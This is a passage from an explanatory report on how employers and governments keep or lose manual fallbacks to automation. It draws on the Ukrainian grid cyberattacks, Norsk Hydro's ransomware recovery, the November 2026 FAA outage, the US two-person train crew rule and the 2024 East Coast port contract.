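This is much firmer evidence than the IMF study's finding that epidemics led to robot purchases, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained and doesn't show that ageing will produce a machine for every job. Robots could already weld and paint when factory workforces began to age, but hauliers couldn't buy a truck that drove itself across Japan, so they turned down jobs and shared loads. Similarly, American growers without a suitable harvester produced less when they lost their Mexican workers.

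### How a slow shortage differs from an emergency

The cost model from the first section shows why a mild but permanent shortage can have as much effect as a severe emergency. In its main example, workers cost 10 a year, and avoiding an extra 4 a year during a two-year emergency was worth about 6.9 today. Avoiding a permanent increase of 0.7 a year is worth 7 at the same discount rate of 10%. A firm that expects labour to become 7% more expensive permanently therefore has as much reason to automate as one facing a 40% increase for two years. It can also wait for machines to improve instead of buying whatever is available in a crisis.

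Advance warning gives governments time to make rules, though they may not use all of it. Japan had permits, supervisors' duties and standards for monitoring equipment in place years before any truck needed them, and it never had to issue an emergency waiver. But it was slower to help hauliers use their existing drivers better. Only months before the cap took effect, the government was preparing an extra budget with about ¥16 billion for the problem, Air Freight News reported. Parliament revised the logistics laws after the cap was in force.

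Gradual change is also easier on workers. If driverless trucks spread as drivers retire, companies may not need to dismiss many people, and younger drivers could train as supervisors or take local routes. For now the shortage has strengthened drivers' position, since new laws require customers to stop keeping them waiting for hours.

However, a slow shortage has no end date on which people would return. New Jersey's toll collectors were waiting at home when the authority reopened their booths. A long-distance driver who retires in 2030 will not be available in 2040, and a young person who expects trucks to drive themselves has little reason to learn the job. If the automated system failed, the local drivers at each end of the expressway could take over some trucks. But in the earlier example they would have worked only 20 of the original 80 hours, so there would be far too few of them to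 keep all the freight moving.

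## Cyberattacks and the return to manual operation

Cyberattacks on electricity distributors in Ukraine and an aluminium maker in Norway stopped their automation without warning. Staff could still come to work, and the companies needed people for work that machines had been doing the day before. These emergencies contradict the claim that crises remove people from the operation of critical systems, at least while they last. Japanese freight companies could face much the same problem if driverless trucks failed, and they have yet to find out what they would do.

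### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, intruders took over the computers that three Ukrainian electricity distributors used to control their substations, and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Substations change the voltage of electricity on its way to homes, and contain large switches, called circuit breakers, that can disconnect a whole district. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives the number of affected substations as at least 27. The true number must have been higher, since one of the three companies, Kyivoblenergo, reported 30 on its own.

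The intruders also disabled operators' computers and the devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not turn the power back on from the control room. Crews went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. Kyivoblenergo's substations were off for about three hours, and all three companies had restored power within about six hours. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that operators recovered quickly by disconnecting infected computers from the grid and switching to manual operation.

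The distributors could restore power by hand because they had kept the hand controls when they automated their substations. They also still had crews who worked on the equipment and lived within driving distance. Kim Zetter, who investigated the attack for Wired, pointed out that many American control systems had no manual backup, so a similar attack in the United States could have taken much longer to undo. A year later, another attack cut power to part of Kyiv, and staff at the national transmission company again switched to manual operation and restored power in a little over an hour.

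SANS and E-ISAC rate the 2015 outage as minor on a national scale, because it affected few of Ukraine's customers and did not last long. But two months later, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's industrial cybersecurity team, ICS-CERT, reported that all three distribution companies were still running under constraints. Nobody has published how many extra people this took. If a company had to keep one person at each of 30 substations day and night, it would need 126 people working 40 hours a week to do what a few operators had done from one room. In 2020 New York's grid company isolated its operators to protect its control room, whereas the Ukrainian companies had lost the use of theirs and needed people at the substations.

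ICS-CERT advised operators everywhere to write and practise plans for safely running a process or shutting it down, on the assumption that the control system might be actively undermining safe operation. The Ukrainian crews could restore service by hand, but in many other systems staff can at most stop the process without hurting anyone.

### Norsk Hydro's plants

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with about 35,000 employees, lost much of its computer network to ransomware on 19 March 2019. Ransomware scrambles files so the owner cannot use them, and the attackers demand money to restore them. Staff in the plants were the first to notice when their computers stopped working, and they told headquarters. Managers then shut down and isolated the whole network to stop the damage from spreading. The company refused to pay and rebuilt its machines from backups.

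Meanwhile the plants tried to work without the network. Staff pulled manuals out of filing cabinets, and the company called in retired employees who remembered how to do the work without computers. The results depended heavily on what a plant made. According to Hydro's own account, *2019*, the businesses that refine alumina, smelt and roll aluminium and produce power kept output close to normal, although the manual procedures took a lot of work. Moody's notes that several extrusion plants, which push hot metal through a die to make shaped parts, had to shut down.

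Output in the extrusion business fell by about half at first. More than two weeks after the attack, Claims Journal (2019) reported that three of the business's four units were back to about 90% of normal output, but that the fourth, which makes building systems, was at 75%. Even the plants close to normal relied on workarounds that differed from site to site. Computer Weekly reported that most of the company's production was at or near normal by the end of April.

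The difference probably has more to do with information than with manual skill. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so an experienced crew can keep it running from memory and a paper manual. An extrusion plant makes parts to order, and a worker who can run the press by hand still needs to know which die to fit, how long to cut the metal and which customer ordered it. Hydro kept that information on the network it had just switched off, so a printed order list might have helped these plants as much as a retired press operator.

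Hydro estimated that the first week cost 300 to 350 million kroner, and later put the total at around 800 million, or about $90 million. Most of the total was lost sales. BTW Media lists insurance compensation of 216 million kroner in the 2019 accounts and 496 million in the 2020 accounts. Insurers therefore covered 712 million, nearly 90% of the later estimate.

That is good for Hydro but weakens the reason to prepare. Suppose that better preparation for manual work would halve such a loss, saving 400 million kroner, and that a company expects an attack like this once in fifty years. The preparation is then worth an average of 8 million a year. But if insurers would bear 89% of the loss, less than 1 million of that goes to the company, which will spend more than that only if the insurer requires it or lowers the premium in return. The once-in-fifty-years figure is invented, but the same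 problem arises however often attacks are expected.

### How the ability fades

Both companies relied on skills that their staff had learned before automation or had kept up since. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on industrial plants and aircraft by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why such skills tend to disappear. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge cites research showing that after about half an hour, even motivated people can no longer do a good job of watching something that rarely changes.

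Taking over is harder still, because operators who have only watched a process for years lose their sense of how quickly it responds. They overcorrect and then have to correct the correction. They also take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than operators who control the process every day. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills. The most reliable automation may therefore need the most spending on training, because it gives staff the least practice.

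Later research broadly supports this and shows which abilities decline first. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined the results of several decades of experiments. After more than a year without practice, people performed 1.4 standard deviations worse than when they had just finished training, so the average person did worse than about 92% of the newly trained. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones.

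Stephen Casner and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2014 when they tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still fly by hand, though they seldom did so. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. This complicates manual fallback, because closing a breaker takes only a few seconds, but knowing which one to close is difficult.

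The best-known recent figures come from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In 2025 they reported that, when working without the AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The doctors had used the AI for only a few months. The study compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also does not show whether the doctors would recover with practice.

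Retirement removes the skill altogether, and can leave a crew unable to run a plant by hand well before the last experienced person has left. Suppose that everyone at a plant can run it by hand on the day it is automated, that 8% of staff leave at random each year, and that nobody trains their replacements in manual work. After ten years 43% of the staff still know how, and after twenty years 19% do. If a crew of five needs three people with the skill, only 38% of crews could run the plant by hand after ten years, and 5% after twenty. Hydro's appeal to its pensioners was a way round this problem, but such appeals work only while there are retired staff healthy enough to help.

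Written procedures and manual equipment also go out of date. A procedure that tells someone to close a valve the plant moved two years ago is dangerous, and nobody is likely to notice the error if nobody uses the procedure. Engineers also remove hand controls when they renew equipment, since a switch that no one has touched in a decade looks like an unnecessary expense. The Pennsylvania Turnpike is removing its means of collecting tolls by hand as it replaces toll plazas with gantries. People can relearn skills in months if someone is willing to teach them, but a substation without hand controls needs new hardware to be operated manually.

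### A "retro" law for the American grid

The Ukrainian crews' success led some American senators to propose keeping older technology in the power grid. *S. 3018, the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, 2017) records a hearing on the first version of the bill in July 2016, about half a year after the attack. Senators Angus King and Jim Risch reintroduced it the next year. Route Fifty's *Plan to Dumb-Down the Power Grid In Name of Cybersecurity Passes Senate* (2018) reported that they called their approach "retro" because it would look at analogue, nondigital and physical systems that could limit the effects of an attack. Security Today (2019) reported that some security experts considered a return to manual operation a legitimate way to secure the grid, while others expected it to be costly and inefficient.

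Congress passed the measure in December 2019 as part of the annual defence act. The measure required the energy secretary to run a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories with companies that volunteered. The laboratories would look for weaknesses in the companies' most critical control systems and evaluate ways to isolate and defend them, including "analog and nondigital control systems", single-purpose control systems, and physical controls. A working group would assess the results and draw up a national engineering strategy, and the secretary would report to Congress on whether the strategy was feasible. The Senate's 2018 bill offered $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for the working group, according to PubKGroup.

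The law lists kinds of equipment, and an analogue device does not necessarily need a person to operate it. A spring-loaded pressure valve protects a boiler whether or not anyone is in the building. Under the law, utilities could therefore keep people who are able to run the grid by hand, or they could add simple machinery that limits the damage when software fails.

In its National Cyber-Informed Engineering Strategy, published in June 2022, the Department of Energy asked engineers to consider attacks when they first design a plant, and to find physical ways of preventing the worst outcomes instead of relying on security software added later. This includes planning to operate without digital systems, which can include manual work. But the strategy mainly covers training engineers and designing equipment, and it does not require any utility to keep a crew practised in manual operation.

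There also seems to be no public evaluation of how many companies installed an analogue or human-operated backup because of the pilot. The clearest sign that utilities are preserving manual control is an industry project to develop "supplemental operating strategies", which are ways to run the grid without its digital layer. Kauffman's *The 'MacGyver Project'* summarises an interview with Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, whose members have been developing these strategies. Aaronson wants them to keep the "pistol grip" handles that let a worker open or close a circuit at a substation.

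Another reason Aaronson gives for this is that an attacker might feed operators false data without disabling all their computers, so that they no longer know whether to believe their screens. A worker standing in front of a breaker can see whether it is open. No public account ties the project to the Act, though, and Aaronson says utilities must make sure they do not lose the handles, which suggests that some already have.

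Official advice has become more explicit about practising manual operation. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, together with the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy, advised operators of industrial systems to maintain the ability to run them manually. It also advised them to test this ability routinely, along with their ability to disconnect a system from outside networks and run it in isolation. This guidance is voluntary. The binding reliability standard for American grid operators requires them to test a backup for the control centre for at least two hours each year, but that backup usually relies on computers too.

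### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large American organisations lost important systems within a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) described the main ones.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools worldwide | Defect in a network fix |
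| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Radio and radar links | Flood of data on its network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments | Software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store and music service | Internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | Internal classified network | Systems that did not restart after security patches |

The government and the companies found no evidence that an attack caused any of these failures or that the failures were connected. Maintenance was a more common factor. The patches at the National Security Agency were for flaws that AI had helped to find in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. If AI keeps finding flaws faster, organisations will have to change their software more often, and some of those changes will go wrong. Even organisations that are never attacked would then benefit from knowing how to work without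 a system.

The failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, is the most informative about what staff can do. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the agency's account. Devices on the FAA's communications network began making about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, which overwhelmed older equipment. Radar and radio became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The agency stopped all departures at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and flights did not resume until 8:15 p.m. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stoppage.

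About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the failure began, and all of them landed safely. This was possible partly because some radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, so controllers could still talk to and track aircraft while trying to work out what had gone wrong. They also had procedures for lost communications. Bohrer and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Why a problem on the ground can affect flights thousands of miles*, list what pilots and controllers could still have used in a worse failure. Pilots can talk directly to other aircraft nearby, their instruments warn them of traffic, and many planes carry satellite phones. Controllers in a tower without radio can use a bright light to signal whether it is safe to land.

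None of these methods would let controllers handle a normal day's traffic. To hand a flight to a colleague, a controller passes it to the colleague's screen and then tells the pilot to change frequency, which requires working radar and radio at both ends. So the controllers' fallback was to clear the airspace safely and keep most aircraft on the ground until technicians repaired the network. Military, police and life-saving flights continued. In ICS-CERT's terms, the controllers could carry out a safe shutdown, whereas the crews in Ukraine had been able to keep the system operating.

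The agency's technical backups did not help much because the trouble affected controllers' backup lines as well as their primary ones (Funk, 2026, *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide*). A second line adds less protection than it seems to if it depends on the same network as the first. One advantage of having people as the backup is that controllers can remember where the aircraft were a minute ago without the network, although that memory is useful for only a few minutes.

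### Who gets the money afterwards

Engineers stopped the flood by cutting off the two sites it came from, then disabled the function responsible on the routers there and on about 60 similar ones. The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that, according to L3Harris, a switch from copper wire to optical fibre had made the incompatibility worse. L3Harris asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, thought its device had worked as the installer configured it.

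The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators on 2 December that L3Harris had set up a router wrongly and that nobody had monitored the network adequately. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reported that he also admitted the FAA had not supervised the contractor closely enough, and said it had been hard to find people with the necessary skills. Controllers had noticed the symptoms on their screens and radios, much as Hydro's plant workers had noticed that their computers had stopped working. But the FAA had too few staff who understood the network well enough to catch the mistake before it affected controllers.

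Duffy responded by asking Congress for $50 billion, up from an earlier request for $30 billion, to build a new telecommunications system and replace other old equipment. Congress had already provided $12.5 billion in 2025. Nick Daniels, president of the controllers' union, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the $30 billion request had included no additional money for controllers (Hurt, 2026, *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*). He had taken no position on the larger request because its details were unclear. He wants the government to spend on controllers' pay and working conditions too. The 3,500 safe landings make his argument reasonable, even though a union president would make it after any outage.

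There is also a good case for new equipment. If controllers lose their radar because a network is fragile, training them to cope is a poor substitute for fixing the network, and more controllers would not have let the cancelled flights take off. But the new system could also fail. This failure began during an upgrade, even though L3Harris had completed similar work at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic.

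Spending after the earlier attacks followed much the same pattern. Hydro cleaned or rebuilt its computers and reorganised its security team to detect attacks sooner. ICS-CERT's recommendations after the Ukrainian attack are nearly all about networks and passwords, apart from the advice to practise contingency plans. The Securing Energy Infrastructure Act went further by calling for a study of what could work without software, but it proposed $11.5 million for the work. Duffy's request is more than 4,000 times as large. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since one pays for a study and the other for a national network, but Congress has not followed the study with a programme to pay for trained crews.

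Companies have ordinary reasons for letting manual fallbacks lapse. An engineer can correct a fault in 60 routers once, and the correction stays in place. A manual fallback costs money every year, in wages, training and hours spent away from other work, and it appears to produce nothing until the next failure. Managers can also point to a new system as evidence that they have dealt with the cause of the last outage. Spending on the fallback can fall without anyone deciding to abandon it, for example when a company doesn't replace a retiring employee or orders a substation without a handle for manual operation.

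These incidents made people who can run systems by hand more necessary for hours or months, and gave employers good evidence that they are worth keeping, but there is little sign that employers hired or trained many more of them as a result. The main exception is the utilities' effort to keep their hand controls. The outcome in air traffic control is still undecided, because Congress had not approved the $50 billion by early December and several lawmakers doubted that it would provide the full amount.

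## Train crews and dockworkers protected by rules

A company can let its manual fallback lapse unless it is obliged to keep the workers who provide that fallback. American railways and the container ports on the East and Gulf Coasts are under such obligations. A federal rule that followed a disaster generally requires two people on a freight train, and a union contract that followed a strike forbids port terminals that run without people.

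### The train at Lac-Mégantic

Late on 5 July 2013, the only crew member of a train carrying crude oil parked it for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, a small town in Quebec. He set seven hand brakes, too few to hold the train, and left a locomotive running to keep the air brakes pressurized. Then he went to a hotel. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down. Air slowly leaked from the brakes, and soon after 1 a.m. the train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded. The disaster killed 47 people and forced 2,000 to leave their homes.

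A second crew member might have set more brakes or noticed that seven were too few, but might equally have gone to the hotel too. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident. The Canadian government acted long before they reported. Within three weeks of the disaster, it required at least two people on trains carrying dangerous goods, which restored the position the company had cut.

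### Eleven years to an American rule

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor manages the train, talks to dispatchers and deals with anything unusual, such as a mechanical fault. No federal rule set a minimum, and some railways had started running trains with only an engineer.

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026) recounts how the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) changed its position on crew size twice. In August 2013 the FRA asked an advisory committee whether crew size affected safety, but the committee's working group could not agree. In March 2016 the agency proposed a two-person minimum anyway. It withdrew the proposal in May 2019, during President Trump's first term, because its accident data did not show that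 one-person crews were less safe. It also argued that a minimum would hold back automation, and tried to stop states from setting their own.

Another appeals court threw out the withdrawal in 2021. The judges thought it amounted to a national licence for one-person crews, which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had issued without answering the safety concerns that most commenters had raised. The FRA proposed a rule again in July 2022 and received about 13,500 comments, more than 98.5% of them in favour. It issued the final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements*, in April 2024, and the rule took effect that June.

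A railway can still use one-person crews if it meets the conditions below.

| Operation | What a one-person crew requires |
|---|---|
| Small or regional railway, already running one-person crews for two years | Notice to the FRA, safety procedures and an alerter |
| Small or regional railway, new operation without hazardous materials | The same |
| Small or regional railway, new operation with hazardous materials | FRA approval |
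| Any of the largest railways | FRA approval |

To get approval, a railway must submit a risk assessment and show that its plan is at least as safe as using two people. The public has 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the application. An approved railway must report safety data every year. On a one-person train, an alerter monitors the engineer. It sounds an alarm if the engineer does nothing for a while, and stops the train if the engineer still does not respond.

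The exceptions allow a train much like the one at Lac-Mégantic, which belonged to a regional railway. A similar American company with two years' experience of one-person crews may keep using them to carry crude oil. The 2022 proposal would have banned this, but the FRA dropped the ban from the final rule. An alerter would not have helped at Lac-Mégantic, because it works only while someone is supposed to be driving.

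### Does a second person prevent accidents?

The railways argued in court that no data show one-person crews are less safe. The FRA largely conceded this. In 2016 it said it had no reliable statistics either way, and in 2024 it described the rule's benefits in words because it could not put a value on them.

The FRA based its case on other kinds of evidence. Six research reports found that engineers and conductors think and work as a team, get tired, and face new mental demands from computerised controls. Some freight trains had grown to nearly three miles long. Automatic braking systems, which prevent collisions and speeding, still broke down, and the FRA listed eight safety functions of a conductor that these systems do not perform. Former crew members described close calls. In one, a small child on the track did not respond to the horn and bell, so the conductor ran out onto the front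 of the engine to get the child's attention. Others described conductors opening a crossing blocked by a stopped train to let an ambulance through.

Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented from the ruling. She pointed out that the FRA had not named one accident caused by having one person on board instead of two, and that it was relying on mostly the same research it had found insufficient in 2019. The agency also cited a rise of more than 40% in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022, but Branch objected that it had not connected these accidents to crew size. Her objection is strong because most trains had two people on board throughout that period, so the rise mainly shows that two-person crews also make mistakes.

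The missing data are weak evidence that one person is enough. Suppose that two-person trains have one serious accident every 10 million miles, and that one-person trains run 5 million miles a year. Over five years, the one-person trains would average 2.5 serious accidents if they were equally safe, and 5 if they were twice as dangerous. But there would be an 11% chance of five or more accidents even if they were equally safe, and a 12% chance of two or fewer if they were twice as dangerous. The accident rate and mileage are invented, but the example shows how a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for years.

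The FRA was partly responsible for the lack of data. In 2016 federal accident investigators asked it to record how many people were in the controlling cab in each accident, because its form covered only the number on the whole train. European experience does not settle the question either. Freight trains there usually have a single driver, but they are far shorter than the longest American ones, so the driver has a shorter walk back to a faulty wagon.

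On balance, there is good evidence that a second person helps after a train stops, when somebody has to set brakes, find a fault or clear a crossing. There is much weaker evidence that a second person helps prevent collisions, which automatic braking is designed to prevent. Union Pacific, one of the railways that challenged the rule, had wanted to move some conductors into trucks that would drive out to trains needing help. That might provide much of the benefit with fewer people, depending on how long the truck takes to arrive.

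### The rule in late 2026

The appeals court upheld the rule two to one on 11 August 2026. The majority held that a regulator may act on research, testimony and reasonable predictions, and does not have to wait for enough crashes to produce statistics. News reports up to early December mention no further appeal.

The judges ruled only that the FRA had acted within its powers and explained its decision reasonably, not that two people are safer than one. The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* objects that one-person crews have been operating safely and that Congress had declined to set a minimum crew size. The Association of American Railroads had called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary" on the day it came out (Lassen, 2024, *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*).

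The parties also disagreed about costs. Some commenters warned that the rule could push freight onto trucks, which may be less safe. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) replied that its cost estimate was lower than theirs and that it did not expect this shift. In 2016 it had estimated that its earlier proposal would cost up to $27.7 million over ten years, enough to pay for perhaps 20 to 30 conductors. Branch complained that the 2024 analysis left out the labour costs of complying with the rule. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the railways said they would have switched to one-person crews without the rule, and the court discounted the resulting costs partly because the FRA might still approve such crews. If the railways would have made that switch, the rule is protecting many jobs.

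The politics have shifted since 2019. The engineers' union BLET thanked the Trump administration for defending the rule in court. In May 2026 a House committee voted 54 to 11 to add a rail safety bill, including a two-person crew requirement, to a larger transport bill. Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026) reported that Trump backed the rail safety bill while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections. The railways say the safety bill would cost them billions, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

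Such a law would make the requirement harder to remove. Without one, a future FRA could repeal the rule if it gave adequate reasons, or keep the rule and approve many one-person operations. The agency also expects its rule to override state laws on crew size, so a state might be unable to require a second person where the FRA had approved a one-person crew.

### The 2024 port strike

Dockworkers from Maine to Texas got their protection from their employers. Their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), broke off contract talks in June 2024 after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was using automatic gates to let trucks through without union labour. On 1 October about 45,000 members walked out.

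The dockworkers returned to work after three days, when employers offered to raise top pay by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reported that the truce depended on settling the dispute over automation by 15 January.

The Conference Board, a business research group, forecast that the strike would cost $540 million a day, while JPMorgan analysts forecast $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day. Over three days, the total would be about $1.6 billion by the first estimate and more than $11 billion by the second. The lower figure is probably closer to the true cost, because a short strike delays most cargo without destroying its value, and many importers had brought goods in early.

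The two sides reached a deal on 8 January 2025. Union members ratified it on 25 February (Progressive Railroading, *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX*, 2025), with nearly 99% voting in favour (Schuler, *East and Gulf Coast Ports Avoid Chaos*, 2025). The union's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protections against automation". But the union had earlier refused even semi-automation, and *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* (The Maritime Executive) describes the deal as a compromise.

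### What the contract allows

The *Master Contract* of the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, runs until 30 September 2030 and sets different rules for different kinds of equipment.

| Equipment | Terms until 2030 |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment | Banned |
| Cranes that load and unload ships | No remote operation |
| New cranes that stack containers in the yard | Remote operation allowed, with minimum staffing |
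| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Continue with their current staffing |
| Minor technology that does not affect jobs or hours | Allowed if the union and employer co-chairs of a joint committee agree |
| Other new technology | Allowed after negotiation or arbitration |

The ban on full automation gives workers limited protection. The contract defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction", so a terminal where one person watched fifty machines would arguably not count as fully automated. The ban is also not new. FreightWaves reported the same definition in the 2018 contract, and S&P Global (2023) noted that the earlier agreement allowed partial automation only with protections for workers.

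The terms for yard cranes are more demanding. When a terminal is serving both ships and trucks, it must have at least one operator for each new crane. The operator may work remotely but must control the vertical and horizontal movement of the cargo, with software assisting. When the terminal is serving only ships, the local union and employers negotiate the number of operators. In the terms used for the bridge keeper, the contract keeps ship cranes under on-site operation and lets new yard cranes move to remote operation, but prevents supervisory operation of those yard cranes when the terminal is busiest.

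Fortune reported that ports would have to hire new workers when they introduced technology. The contract contains no general hiring quota, but a terminal that adds ten yard cranes will need ten operators for its busy periods. If technology allows someone to do the work elsewhere, employers must still keep it in the port area and give it to union members rather than move it to a cheaper city.

An employer that wants other new technology must notify the union before buying it, describe its effects and propose how many people will work with it. The local parties then have 120 days to negotiate. If they fail, a national committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve the dispute. If the committee also fails, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The union can therefore delay a machine for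 about seven months plus the hearing, but it cannot veto one that the contract permits.

The union can also demand an independent audit of whether new technology performs as the employer said it would. A terminal that breaks the terms pays $10,000 a day. The top wage has been $54 an hour since October 2026, so the daily fine equals the pay for about 23 eight-hour shifts, and a large terminal might save more by breaking the terms than it pays in fines. As a stronger sanction, the union may withhold labour if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation, despite a general ban on strikes during the contract.

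### Are automated ports more productive?

A terminal's productivity can be measured in containers moved per crane hour, per worker or per hectare, and a machine may improve one of these measures while worsening another. Yard cranes that stack containers closely, for example, save land but do not necessarily unload ships faster.

In 2018 the consultancy McKinsey reported that automation had cut ports' operating costs by 15 to 35%, but that productivity had fallen by 7 to 15%, although operators had expected it to rise. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. Automated terminals tend to be in places with expensive labour or little land, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the machines. Still, an employer can apparently profit from automating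 a port without making it faster.

The West Coast has the best American evidence, though interested parties paid for much of it. Dockworkers there belong to a different union, the ILWU, which agreed in 2008 to let employers automate. According to the *Technology Automation Fact Sheet* (2025) from the Pacific Maritime Association, which represents the employers, the union received substantial benefits in return, and the contract now includes a pay guarantee and training. The association commissioned a 2022 study from Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, which found that paid union hours had risen by 31.5% since 2015 at the two automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach, and by 13.9% at the other terminals there. The union funded research by the Economic Roundtable, which estimated the same year that automation had reduced employment at the two ports by 572 full-time jobs a year.

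Both findings could be correct. If a terminal doubles its cargo and needs 30% more hours of labor, its dockworkers get more work, but each container takes about 35% less labor. Whether that counts as a loss of jobs depends on whether the extra cargo would have come without the machines or gone to a neighboring terminal.

### Protection by regulators and protection by strikes

Train crews depend on a regulator partly because their power to strike is limited. In December 2022 Congress imposed a contract on railway workers before they could walk out, although members of several unions had voted against it. Dockworkers are freer to strike, though a president can ask a court to suspend a damaging port strike for 80 days. President Biden declined to do so in October 2024.

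The FRA has to justify its rule on safety grounds, so a railway that can show a one-person crew is as safe as a two-person crew can request an exception. Dockworkers can protect a job simply because they want to keep it, without proving that it makes anyone safer. This makes their protection stronger while it lasts but gives the public less reason to support it. The FRA rule also stays in force until somebody removes it, whereas the port contract ends on a set date and the union will have to win the same terms again.

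By then employers will have more reason to automate. The three lost days matter little, since they are about 0.14% of six years. The threat of a longer strike matters more, and the wages matter a great deal. If prices rise by 3% a year, the contract will raise top pay by about 35% in real terms. In the main example of the first section's cost model, that rise would increase the yearly saving from machines from 1 to 4.5, which is worth three times the cost of the changeover. The actual gain would be smaller, because automated terminals still need well-paid mechanics and operators.

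Workers' power to stop work gives employers a reason to replace them, but that power can also prevent employers from doing so. The outcome depends on what the union asks for. Since 1960, East Coast employers have paid royalties on container cargo that union members do not pack or unpack, and some of this money supplements dockworkers' wages. The contract also keeps the 1996 and 1998 cuts to the size of work gangs. In these cases, the union accepted fewer workers for a given amount of cargo, and royalties compensated for some of the lost work. The West Coast union found a similar concession hard to reverse. S&P Global reported that the union's 2023 deal fixed the number of mechanics at automated terminals, but that the union had less success in offsetting its earlier concessions.

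### What workers can decide about the machines

The train rule requires a second crew member but gives that person no new authority over the train's software. A conductor can notice smoke, challenge the engineer or pull the emergency brake. Neither the conductor nor the engineer has a say in how the automatic braking system calculates a safe speed or when a railway updates the system. The court observed that the second person apparently does not have to be in the controlling cab. When a railway applies for a one-person crew, its workers can comment like any other member of the public, and the FRA decides. The staffing rules for existing nuclear plants likewise set how many operators must be present.

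Dockworkers have somewhat more influence because they learn about a machine before their employer buys it and can ask for an audit if it does not behave as promised. Dennis Daggett, a senior ILA official, stressed this early involvement when the union described the deal, according to Supply Chain Dive. The requirement that a crane operator control the cargo's movement also restricts the software directly, because a terminal may not install a system that moves cargo on its own while the operator watches.

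Most of the procedure, however, concerns how many people will work with a machine and what jobs they will do. A terminal's planning software can choose which container to move next, where to put it and how fast to work, while the operator keeps a job carrying out those choices. Like Amazon's warehouse pickers, dockworkers could then stop the whole operation but decide very little of what happens while it runs. Melissa Atkins, a labour lawyer, told Supply Chain Dive that the new contract would not end conflict over automation and AI in the ports.

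## Policies to keep people necessary after an emergency

The train crew rule and the port contract protect workers in ordinary times. In an emergency, governments often suspend such rules, and employers may have installed machines by the time the rules return. To keep people necessary, a government could put a time limit on the suspension, set the number of staff, require staff to practise working by hand, pay firms to keep them, or require a person to oversee the machine.

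### Sunset clauses on emergency waivers

A sunset clause ends an emergency waiver on a set date unless someone renews it. It can discourage firms from replacing workers with machines long before that date, because a machine is worth less to a firm that expects to use it only briefly. In the main example of the first section's cost model, machines cost 15 to install, save 1 a year in normal times and save another 4 a year during a two-year emergency. Suppose a staffing rule normally prevents a firm from using the machines, and the government waives it. If the firm expects the waiver to become permanent, the machines are worth about 16.9, so it buys them. If it is sure it must bring its workers back after two years, the machines are worth only about 8.7, which is less than they cost. Buying makes sense only if the firm puts the chance of a permanent waiver above about 76%.

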